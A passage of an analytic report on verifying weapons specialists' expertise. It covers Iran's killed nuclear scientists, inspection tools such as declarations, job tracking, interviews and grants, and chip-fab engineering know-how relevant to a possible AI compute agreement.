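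The total of 19 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025). This Washington research group added eight people whom Iranian media had named, but it could not connect any of them to the weapons programme. One was an artificial intelligence researcher who may have died only because a building opposite his home exploded. Another was the wife of a man on the Israeli list. Iranian accounts of a third are confused, and he may have been either a young engineer or a scholar of international relations. The number of weapons specialists among the 19 reported deaths may therefore be much closer to 11.

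Several of the 11 had worked in more than one field, so the figures below add up to more than 11.

| Field | Specialists among the 11 |
|---|---|
| Explosives and their detonation | 6 |
| Devices that supply the first neutrons for a chain reaction | 4 |
| Measuring the results of component tests | 4 |
| Computer simulation | At least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Gas centrifuges (theory) | 2 |
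| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |

Nine of the 11 had worked in the Amad Plan, the nuclear weapons programme that Iran wound down in 2003 and early 2004. All had links to SPND, the defence ministry organisation that Western governments regard as the plan's successor, and at least six had been senior managers there. Their average age was 60. Ten held or had held university posts.

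The legality of the killings is disputed. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but some legal scholars think it may not protect scientists who belong to the armed forces or take a direct part in hostilities. Laurie Blank, a specialist at Emory University, told the Associated Press that outsiders lacked the facts to judge whether the killings were legal.

### Whether the knowledge died with them

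European governments quickly said that Iran's nuclear knowledge had survived the attacks. "Strikes cannot destroy the knowledge Iran has acquired over several decades," the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, told parliament. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expected the next generation of doctoral students to work from surviving blueprints. He thought that killing people and bombing plants together would delay Iran longer than either alone, but that it would eventually rebuild. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* calls Iran's nuclear knowledge "disrupted" but argues that bombing cannot eliminate it, because Iran has probably trained many scientists.

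In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, warns that if the Iranian state broke down, its scientists might sell what they know. Her worry makes sense only if much of the expertise survives. Iran's state broadcaster also insists that the knowledge is safe, in Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), but it would be unlikely to admit the opposite.

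The Institute for Science and International Security accepts that knowledge is hard to destroy but points out that people can forget, lose or suppress it. Because Iran feared leaks, the Institute thinks it likely that only a few people knew the latest developments in full and understood how the parts of a weapon would fit together. Their successors would have less information, fear for their lives and wonder which colleagues were informants. Zarka went further, saying that the dead "basically had everything in their mind" and that their loss would set Iran back by quite a number of years.

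The premise is plausible. South Africa also told its weapons staff only what each needed to know, and in any programme run that way only a few managers understand the whole. But the Institute infers that this was true of Iran, and some of its own evidence suggests that Iran had tried to prevent it. The Institute draws on programme documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018, including records of meetings in August and September 2003, when Iran was shrinking the Amad Plan. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, one of the 11, told his colleagues to document all their work and said that staff numbers would not fall. Another scientist urged them not to lose good people. Those at the meetings planned to divide the work into a secret part and an open part that they could explain as something else.

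Several of the participants then spent two decades in universities, supervising students in related fields. The Institute itself describes those students as potential recruits for the secret programme. Israel also destroyed a copy of the archive at SPND's apparent headquarters, but other copies may well exist.

So Iran probably lost the judgement of the people who had last tried to put a whole weapon together, which is hard to replace. It probably kept the written record and its supply of trained physicists. Most of what the 11 knew about a large weapons programme was over twenty years old, although unlike Iraq's centrifuge engineers they had stayed close to the subject. Their average age was 60, so many of them would soon have retired anyway.

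Both views can seem plausible because the delay also depends on the uranium. If Iran needs longer to recover and prepare its uranium than its surviving specialists need to design and make the weapon, the killings would not delay a bomb. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, made a similar point when he called the material "the key element" and said the rest was reasonably well known.

### The war of 2026

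The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time they tried harder to remove the expertise. The first wave killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian. A strike in late March killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev (2026) quote an Israeli security source whose list of targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". They also describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a nuclear scientist about whom they could find little beyond a few papers and his doctoral studies. Podvig had asked in 2025 where such a campaign would stop, and whether it would extend to killing physics students.

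Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Fox News that Iran would replace the managers and scientists but would struggle to replace their experience, and that the full effect was unclear. His team has counted at least 11 weapons-related sites hit by strikes since 2024.

Other estimates suggest that the effect on Iran's timetable may be small. In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, of Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran had enough uranium and accumulated knowledge to build a simplified bomb within one to two years if the war stopped and Iran decided to build one. South Africa's bombs were of the same basic type, which depends much less on the explosives expertise that six of the 11 had. The Greek outlet Newsbeast reports in *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής* that American intelligence agencies also thought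 the time Iran needed for a weapon had not changed much. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, thought the damage to weapons sites deserved more weight.

The uranium is still the biggest unknown. Before the war of 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that most of it is probably in the bombed complex at Isfahan, and that American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice an attempt to retrieve it. The council also thinks the strikes destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges, but that nearly 4,000 idle ones may be salvageable.

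### No sign of rebuilding, and few inspectors to look for it

In late October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, as NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports. But in February an Israeli research centre, Alma, had described debris clearance, sealed tunnels and efforts to restore damaged infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since sealing a tunnel protects what is inside without repairing anything.

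Grossi's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because Iran still keeps inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites. In mid-November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats.

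If Iran has not started to rebuild, the reason could be the loss of its specialists. But it also lost its plants, President Trump has threatened further strikes, and its leaders may have decided to wait or may never have wanted a bomb. Any one of these would be enough to explain the delay. The attacks hit people, buildings and archives together, so even a long delay would not show how much the people had mattered. Better evidence would be a rebuilding effort that had its uranium and equipment but still got stuck on problems the dead specialists had once solved, though outsiders would probably not learn of it.

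The killings have also made personnel verification harder, partly because the dead were witnesses as well as experts. According to an Associated Press report that the Institute cites, Iran acknowledged to the IAEA in 2011 that one of the 11, Asghar Hashemitabar, worked in its nuclear programme, but it would not let inspectors question him, and they no longer can now that he is dead. At least seven of the 11 had been named on United Nations or American sanctions lists. There is no evidence that Israel chose its targets from those lists, and it clearly had better sources. But a government now asked to declare its weapons specialists has good reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets, and the specialists have even better reason to refuse to be named.

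## What checks on specialists can and cannot establish

Nobody can measure what an engineer knows the way an inspector can weigh uranium or count centrifuges. An exam would not help, because someone who wants to hide a skill can fail on purpose. A government can't surrender the knowledge either, since an engineer who explains everything to an inspector still knows it afterwards. Inspectors therefore have to look at what specialists do: where they work and with whom, where they travel, and what they say when questioned.

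Personnel verification relies on declarations, job tracking and interviews. Other governments can add a fourth measure by paying the specialists to do civilian work.

### Declaring names and posts

A useful declaration gives each person's name, trade, employer, dates and team. It proves nothing on its own, because the government that wrote it may have left people out, so inspectors need to compare it with other sources, such as purchase orders or colleagues' memories of the old programme. If an undeclared name turns up there, they have found an omission and know whom to ask about.

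In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq after a four-year absence. It gave them the right to obtain from Iraq the names of everyone, past or present, who had worked in its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). This included people at the related research and production sites, and so covered workshop staff as well as designers.

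The list soon took on a political importance that had little to do with verification. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, diplomats thought a war could be justified if Iraq refused to identify its specialists or hand them over for questioning. That made honest mistakes in the list dangerous. Any list of several thousand people, many of whom had since changed jobs or emigrated, would contain errors, and inspectors could not easily tell a clerical error from an attempt to hide a team.

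A declaration of past weapons specialists leaves out students who have learned from them since, and outsiders like Johan Meyer, the South African subcontractor in A. Q. Khan's network. A government that wants to cheat can use people it never declared. It must then do without its known veterans or risk somebody noticing their involvement, but that is a serious handicap only if veterans would save it a lot of time.

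### Following jobs and travel

Once inspectors have a list of specialists, they can check it each year against employment records, publications and travel, mainly to find former colleagues who are working together again.

Some of these clusters will be coincidences. Suppose 100 specialists change jobs in a year and each is equally likely to join any of 50 employers. The average employer would hire two of them, but the chance that at least one would hire six or more is slightly above 50%. Real employers differ in size, and specialists prefer firms that need their skills, so large clusters would be more common. Inspectors who investigated every group of six would have a case to investigate in most years even if no government had cheated. They would do better to look for an odd mixture of trades, or for people whose new jobs make no commercial sense.

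Travel is even harder to interpret. In the early 1960s South Africa sent students abroad for postgraduate training, and the American Atoms for Peace programme sponsored some postings to foreign nuclear facilities. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. This is the chief example behind Carrigan's proposal to monitor foreign training. But most of the training was in peaceful technology, and the host governments knew about it because they had offered it. In 1965, a complete record of these trips would have shown a country preparing for nuclear power. Twenty years later, an inspector who already suspected a bomb could have used it to identify who might have built one.

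In 2002, American analysts mistakenly took the survival of Iraq's old teams as a sign that the country had restarted its weapons programme. Inspectors can use employment records to help decide where to go next, but they have to visit a site to establish what people are doing there.

### The right to ask questions

Resolution 1441 also gave inspectors unusually strong powers to interview. They could speak in private to any official or other person in Iraq, at a place of their choice and without an Iraqi observer. They could hold the interview outside Iraq and help the person's family leave too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban that came into force in 1997, gives its inspectors weaker powers. They may interview staff at a site they are inspecting, but representatives of the inspected government sit in and may object to questions they consider irrelevant.

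Both texts give inspectors the power to question people as witnesses, whatever their skills, and neither gives tacit knowledge as the reason. The Convention says that interviews are for establishing relevant facts. In a letter annexed to Resolution 1441, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the heads of the two inspectorates, set out the practical arrangements and refer to people who may have relevant information. None of the fifteen Council members mentions the specialists' skills in the United Nations summary of their statements after the vote.

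Some people outside the Council wanted to target the expertise itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *The brains behind Iraq's arsenal* quotes the view that taking out the key people would take the programme away from Iraq. The closest provision in the resolution was the power to move scientists abroad, but Blix did not want to use it for that purpose. He said that the UN would not "abduct" anybody or become a "defection agency", according to The Vindicator's *Experts say scientists hold keys to secrets*.

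TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that inspectors planned to invite some scientists to Cyprus. The resolution did not explain how to get them and their families out of Iraq. In January 2003 Iraq refused to let its scientists leave for interviews, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), so inspectors could interview them only inside the country. Charles Duelfer, who had helped run UN inspections in the 1990s, told The Christian Science Monitor that even when inspectors found the right people, they were often plainly frightened of saying the wrong thing.

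American officials expected this fear to lift once Saddam had gone. But the Lawrence Journal-World's *Scientists still deny weapons’ existence* reported that the scientists in custody kept saying Iraq had had no banned weapons programmes for years. By the end of July 2003, American officials had interviewed four senior scientists and more than a dozen junior ones. Some had spent months in detention and others had made deals, but all of them denied that Saddam had rebuilt the nuclear programme, according to *Iraqi scientists deny arms efforts* (2003).

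Iraqi scientists who denied that their country had hidden weapons were telling the truth. But a true denial from a frightened scientist sounds much like a lie, and officials who were sure the weapons existed had little reason to believe it. In *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, Hunter and Salama quote Duelfer, who thought the scientists still had good reasons to keep quiet. The Coalition might imprison them, Saddam's supporters might take revenge on anyone who cooperated, and the scientists had lived all their lives under a government that punished candour.

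People who are eager to talk can mislead too. BASIC (2018), a British and American security think tank, counts Iraqi defectors among the misleading sources behind the two governments' case for war. A defector may want asylum, money or an invasion, and a dramatic story helps with all of these.

Interviews are more useful when inspectors can check the answers. If a scientist says a workshop makes rocket parts, for example, inspectors can visit it the same day to check. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA analyst describes how his team questioned Iraqi scientists while also visiting sites, analysing data and following up tips from governments.

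An interviewee's claims about a leader's intentions are harder to test, but there may be no other source. The Iraq Survey Group found no formal written plan for reviving Iraq's weapons programmes and no separate group of planners, so it relied heavily on what Saddam's associates assumed he wanted. Their assumptions are of some use, but they are weak evidence. Interviews under an AI agreement raise similar doubts. Baker and colleagues list them as one possible check but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well people can lie.

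### What forty interviews would find

Suppose a government has declared 1,000 specialists, 50 of whom work on a secret project, and inspectors pick 40 people at random to interview. Each pick has a 5 per cent chance of being a participant, so the chance of interviewing at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent.

Most participants, however, will say nothing useful. If only one in ten reveals anything, each interview has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a real lead, and the chance of getting at least one from all forty interviews is about 18 per cent. Some innocent people will also seem suspicious because they forget dates, contradict colleagues or hide something unrelated, such as a bribe. If one innocent person in a hundred does, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32 per cent.

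A suspicious interview should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate. In forty interviews, inspectors would come across at least one that seemed suspicious about 44 per cent of the time if there were a secret project, and about 33 per cent of the time if there were none. An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a project should raise that to only about 36 per cent. Forty interviews with nothing suspicious should also reassure the analyst only slightly.

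The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all the participants are on the list, that inspectors choose at random and that one person's slip does not depend on another's. A government would try to keep participants off the list. If it left off all 50, the chance of interviewing one would be zero. It could also coach everyone in the same cover story, so the interviews would mostly succeed or fail together. But inspectors who question colleagues separately about the same week's work may catch more than one participant in ten.

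Choosing the right people helps much more than asking better questions. Suppose inspectors use employment records to choose forty people, twenty of whom are participants. With the same rates, the chance of a real lead rises to about 88 per cent and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 18 per cent. If inspectors instead interviewed all 1,000 people, they would expect five real leads and nine or ten false ones, which would leave about fifteen workplaces to visit. The visits would be manageable, but the interviews might take a small inspectorate a year or more.

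### Paying specialists to do civilian work

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments helped set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and a similar centre in Kyiv, which supported civilian projects by former weapons scientists, engineers and technicians. From 1998, the United States also tried to bring commercial work to Russia's closed nuclear cities through its separate Nuclear Cities Initiative. Expertise was the stated reason for these programmes, but not for the interview powers.

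According to Hunter and Salama, American threat-reduction programs had by about 2005 put more than $600 million into projects that employed over 58,000 former Soviet scientists, on subjects from bird flu to fuel cells. That is roughly $10,000 per scientist over more than a decade, including equipment. Russian research salaries were so low in the 1990s that even this amount could matter a great deal to a family.

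A scientist who receives a grant has to report results and receive visitors, so someone outside the government knows where he is and what he does for part of the week. The donor does not learn what he does for the rest of it, and a scientist with something to hide can choose not to apply. A microbiologist who studies bird flu poses less risk than an unemployed one, but civilian work can also keep fresh the skills he could use in weapons work.

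Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that about a fifth would consider a job in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may well have caused some of this difference, but the scientists who won them probably had better prospects anyway, and anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to give the answer donors wanted.

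Scientists who consider such a job may also decide not to take it. Carrigan notes that many former Soviet scientists emigrated, but to Western countries. Ritchie thinks the most successful parts of the wider American effort were those that directly eliminated weapons and material. A donor can count destroyed missiles but not the scientists who would have gone to Tehran without a grant.

The scheme for Iraq was smaller and did worse. In April 2004 the Coalition authority proposed spending $102 million to $113 million over several years to retain and redirect weapons scientists. The State Department pledged about $2 million for a science centre. Hunter and Salama found it difficult to trace how much money reached the scientists. John Bolton, then the State Department's head of arms control, had told Congress in June 2003 that giving the scientists civilian jobs would also let the United States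 "keep tabs" on them.

In Iraq, working with the Americans could get a scientist killed. Kay said in October 2003 that one had died immediately after talking to his team and that another had survived six bullets. David Albright argued that the United States should stop trying to keep scientists in Iraq and help them leave. Operation Paperclip was a precedent. It brought 700 German scientists and their families to the United States after the Second World War to keep them from the Soviet Union. Some of them later worked on American nuclear and missile projects, so scientists who are moved abroad can continue weapons work there.

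The Iraqi specialists may not have posed much of a threat. Kay warned Congress in 2003 that their expertise might spread, but two years later he told Hunter and Salama that a country wanting nuclear help would find Khan's network more advanced and far easier to use. Scott Ritter, another former inspector, thought Iraqi weapons work had never been good enough for its export to be a concern.

### Whether a disarmed state should keep its specialists

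All four measures are based on the assumption that a surviving cadre of specialists is a danger. Some writers on nuclear disarmament want the skills to disappear, but others think that keeping them could make disarmament safer.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 that disarmament should be irreversible, but said little about what that meant. Ritchie builds on earlier work that treats irreversibility as a scale, based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a state dismantles its weapons but keeps the components, factories and staff. At the other, it has also given up the means of production. Ritchie would extend the scale to include limits on civilian nuclear power, because a civilian industry maintains related skills. He accepts that a state willing to do whatever it took could probably rearm from any point on the scale.

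Ritchie sees the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the things that move a state along this scale, towards the uninvention MacKenzie and Spinardi described. On this view, an agreement should let the old teams break up, and inspectors who track specialists' jobs would be checking that the teams are doing so.

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, examined the opposite idea, that states giving up their weapons could openly keep the ability to rebuild them. A state that cheated would then gain only a short lead before the others caught up, which would make cheating less tempting and might make governments more willing to disarm. Buffett wants to preserve designers' tacit knowledge for a similar reason, as insurance while the American arsenal shrinks.

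In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) began with some hope for relying on the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons, but lost most of it. In a crisis, each government would want to start rebuilding early for fear of coming second, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready. An enemy could stop the whole process by bombing one essential plant. The threat of rebuilding would also do little to deter a country that wanted nuclear weapons to counter a neighbour's powerful army. Ford still thought that a capacity to rebuild could make governments comfortable with smaller arsenals, though not with having none, and said it was already having this effect on American planners.

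It is also unclear whether a government could keep such a capacity for long. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) lists relearning, keeping skilled staff and resisting gradual decay among the practical difficulties. The United States has tried to keep a similar capacity for nuclear testing, which it stopped in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive required the laboratories to be able to test again within two to three years, and they held exercises and kept a roster of retired staff who could be called back. But according to a 2021 study that Ritchie cites, the test teams had long since dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official said the whole testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

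The time needed to prepare a nuclear test depends on the standard it must meet. In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some rules, but that a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. The United States also had little reason to hurry, since it kept its arsenal and did not need to test. A disarmed state that feared a neighbour might look after its specialists better, although Ritchie expects the political will to fade along with the skills.

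Keeping cadres for reassurance also brings back the problem of measurement. If two rivals each kept a rebuilding team, and one could finish in twelve months and the other in eighteen, the first would have the only bombs for six months. To prevent that, inspectors would have to compare how good the teams were, but they could at best compare their size, age and equipment. They would also struggle to tell a team kept for reassurance from one kept for cheating, since the members might be the same people.

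### Watching people who have broken no law

Most weapons specialists have committed no crime. They took jobs their own governments offered, and some had little choice. Hussein Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb in the late 1970s, and Saddam's government tortured him and imprisoned him for 11 years. Ritter told Hunter and Salama that Iraq's scientists were no more to blame than people who had done similar work elsewhere. Personnel verification would still mean listing such people, following their careers and questioning them because of what they know. An engineer who left a programme at 37, the average in South Africa, could spend the rest of his working life under observation.

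Postwar Iraq shows the harm that suspicion of specialists can do. Coalition forces arrested Huda Ammash in May 2003 because they believed she had helped make anthrax weapons. They released her without charge in December 2005. Rod Barton, a former adviser to the Iraq Survey Group, said she was accused of restarting a biological weapons programme that had not existed. Another detainee, the chemist Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, died in custody. The death certificate gave natural causes, but an autopsy his family requested found a blow to the head. These cases are a reason to insist that suspicion of somebody's expertise never be enough to detain them, even though an occupying army is not an inspectorate and no agreement would authorise such treatment.

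Supporters of checks can reply that governments already vet weapons staff, limit what they may publish and can prosecute them for talking, so a declaration adds less of a burden than it seems to. This is true for designers, who knew the rules when they joined, but less convincing for machinists who left years before the agreement. Neither group agreed to answer to foreign inspectors.

A better reply is to limit the checks. Specialists' skills decay, which weakens the case for verifying people but also supports a time limit, after which those who have left the field would come off the list. Under an agreement, states could also declare posts rather than people, and inspectors would learn a name only when they visit the site. That would offer some protection against the danger Iran's scientists now face, that somebody will use a list of names to choose targets. However, inspectors would no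 longer be able to track anyone who left a declared post.

Voluntary consent to interviews is hard to secure. A scientist could have a right to refuse, but if inspectors treat refusal as a sign of guilt, his government will press him to accept. If inspectors ignore refusals, everyone on a secret project will refuse. Grants avoid most of this difficulty because people apply for them freely, but for the same reason they provide little information about anyone who doesn't apply.

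The objection is strongest against long lists of specialists, because nearly everyone on them is harmless and each name only slightly improves the chance of finding a secret project. It is much weaker for the few dozen senior managers who know how a whole programme fits together. They chose positions of responsibility, a government would find them hard to replace, and inspectors would want to talk to them anyway.

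## What chip engineers know that recipes and machines do not supply

Under an agreement that limits AI computing power, inspectors might want to keep track of the engineers and technicians who run chip fabs. The usefulness of this would depend on how much of the work requires their judgement, beyond what the machines and written recipes provide.

### A thousand chances to ruin a chip

A wafer starts as a bare disc of silicon. One machine deposits a thin film on it, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer. A third projects a pattern of light onto that layer, a step called lithography. A chemical washes away part of the layer to leave the pattern, and a plasma then etches the film wherever it is uncovered. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, polish the surface flat or clean it. Between steps, instruments measure the films and detect particles.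 The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer until it has built the transistors and the wiring between them. Probes then test each chip, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, counted more than a hundred principal steps in making the chips of the time. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 steps for nodes of 40 nanometres and older, and 1,000 to 2,000 for nodes of 16 nanometres and below.

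With so many steps, very small error rates compound. Suppose a chip must survive 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time at one fab, about 37 per cent of its chips will work (0.999^1000). At another fab, where each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent will work. The second fab makes nearly two and a half times as many working chips as the first, though an engineer who looked at any single step would hardly notice the difference between them.

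Fabs lose output in two ways. Some wafers break or are so flawed that staff scrap them, and the share that survives is called the line yield. Some chips, or "dies", on the surviving wafers fail their tests, and the share that passes is called the die yield. Scrapping doubtful wafers early lowers the line yield but raises the die yield, and it saves the cost of finishing those wafers.

A common formula for die yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If there are *D* defects per square centimetre and the chip has an area of *A* square centimetres, the average chip has *D* × *A* defects, and the chance that it has none is e^(−*DA*), where e is about 2.718. Large chips therefore suffer much more than small ones, as these yields show:

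| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip | 4 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 2% |

The most powerful AI chips are about 8 square centimetres, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 60 of them. A fab would get about 27 working chips from a wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only one with 0.5.

Both calculations are simplified. Steps differ in difficulty, and staff can catch some mistakes in time to redo the step. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts, and designers of large chips include spare parts so that a chip with a fault can still be sold. A government could also settle for connecting more, smaller chips, much as it could settle for a crude bomb. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 per cent of 1 square centimetre chips would work. The connected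 chips would be slower and use more electricity than larger ones, because moving data between chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one.

### Finding out what went wrong

Appleyard and her colleagues wrote that many steps depended on "art and know-how rather than science". Engineers did not fully understand these steps and could not easily repeat them on different equipment or in another building.

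The hardest work is finding out why a chip failed its final test, which comes weeks after the step that damaged it. The cause could be any of hundreds of operations, or a combination of two that are each harmless alone. Engineers look for patterns, such as failures that form a ring near the edge of the wafer or appear only on wafers that went through one machine. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has a department for this in Arizona. According to TSMC's job advertisement *YED*, the department is responsible for reducing defects, improving yield and developing inspection methods.

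Machines also have to match one another. A fab runs many copies of the same model, and a recipe tuned on one may give slightly different results on the next. Intel (1998) reported in its technical journal that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, which engineers could once ignore, had begun to matter. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. The physicists who built lasers in the 1970s had the same trouble with the length of a wire.

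Engineers then have to tune each step to the ones around it. A metal layer may consist of films of several materials that pull on each other as they cool, so a change that improves one film can make the next one peel. Intel found that how often and how well technicians serviced a machine also affected the chips.

The length of the hose, like the gloves in Iran's centrifuge workshops, is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. Knowing where to look first when nobody has the answer yet is a skill that is harder to write down. A secret fab that copied a complete and current recipe would need less of this skill, but still some, because its machines, water and building would differ from the original's.

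### What learning curves measure

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied how quickly chipmakers improve with experience, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They estimated that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, after ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many chips, the cost per chip would be about 11 per cent of what it was at the start (0.8^10). Most of the improvement comes from yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90 per cent may be faulty early in a product's life, and fewer than 10 per cent later.

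Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that another firm made. But rivals together make far more chips than any one firm does, so most of a firm's useful experience can still come from them. A firm with a tenth of world output, for example, would get three-quarters of its useful experience from other firms' chips, even though each counts for only a third as much as its own. Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge crossed borders as easily as it moved between firms in the same country.

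A study of seven generations of memory chips found little sign that experience with one generation lowered the cost of the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven. If that holds for today's chips, engineers who worked on an old node would have less of a head start on a new one than their years of experience suggest.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, analysed data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, which are fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. They put the learning rate at about 22 per cent, close to the older figure, but unlike the earlier work, they found that experience with one technology helped a foundry with others. The difference may arise because a foundry runs several nodes side by side and serves many customers.

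Goldberg and her colleagues also found strong learning across borders. They could not tell from their data how it happened, but they suspect that customers, equipment suppliers and engineers who take jobs abroad carry knowledge from one foundry to another. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They stress that such sharing is deliberate and that firms can stop it. A secret fab would miss most of this sharing because it could not let in customers or foreign suppliers.

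None of this shows that the know-how is tacit, because costs fall in the same way whether engineers develop better judgement or write better recipes. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* gives more direct evidence of the engineers' role. It attributes the improvement to deliberate work on yields rather than to the number of chips produced. When a fab introduces a new process, learning on the existing ones slows down because the engineers who debug the new one have less time for them. Skilled engineers' time therefore limits how fast a fab improves, even when its machines and recipes stay the same. The paper also finds that some of the knowledge gained while developing a process is lost when the process moves to a factory, because that knowledge applied only at the development site.

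### Copying what nobody understands

Whenever Intel moved a new process from its development line to a factory, yields fell and then slowly recovered. Staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape on the graph. In the generation with features of about 1 micron (1,000 nanometres), each factory made its own changes and repeated the same learning. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original yields.

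Intel set up new factories using a method it called "Copy EXACTLY!". Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They could make an exception only if an exact copy was physically impossible, for example because European mains electricity has a different voltage and frequency from American, or if the benefit of a change was overwhelming. Intel would not let an engineer use a different pump with fewer bends in its line, even if the engineer promised that the pressure would be the same.

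The new factory then had to match the old one at four levels. Engineers compared each machine's inputs, such as gas flows and temperatures, then its outputs, such as film thickness, then small test structures on the wafer, and finally the finished chips. When a result did not match, they had to find the reason. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because doing so might alter something that nobody was measuring.

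Many engineers hated the policy because they had trained to improve things and their schools had taught them that copying was cheating. In the Stanford talk *Copy Exactly* (STVP, 2024), the manager who introduced the policy recalled that when 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes.

The two factories Intel set up this way for its 0.5-micron generation started with the same yields as the development line. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers had only a few known differences to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. They thought the search would once have taken many weeks.

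The method is good evidence that Intel's written recipes were incomplete, because a company that knew which details mattered would not have needed to copy the bends in its pipes. But it is also evidence that a firm can move a process without anyone being able to explain it, because copying the equipment preserves the details that matter even when the engineers don't know which ones they are. The American engineers who had to make Fogbank again could not copy the original plant because it had closed.

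Intel described its own success in its own journal and did not run a comparable factory the old way at the same time. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing* supports Intel's account with data from other firms as well. Factories introduced new processes more successfully when they had the same equipment as the development line and when they were close to it.

A government could copy a fab exactly only if it had a working one to copy and could buy a second set of the same machines. It would also need the original fab's staff, because Intel had engineers from both sites inspect each other's lines and introduce every later improvement in both places, usually within a week. A country with a large legal chip industry might manage this in secret. A country that had to build a fab from second-hand or home-made machines would have to redo much of the tuning.

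### How TSMC started its fab in Arizona

TSMC had kept its most advanced plants in Taiwan, so its first factory in Arizona is a recent test of how well a company can move an advanced process to another country. According to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), TSMC could not find enough skilled staff in Arizona to install the equipment, and it postponed full production from 2024 to 2025.

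TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that TSMC sent more than 1,000 of its own Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments, which were coming to an end by May 2026. The company was still complaining of labour shortages and slow visas.

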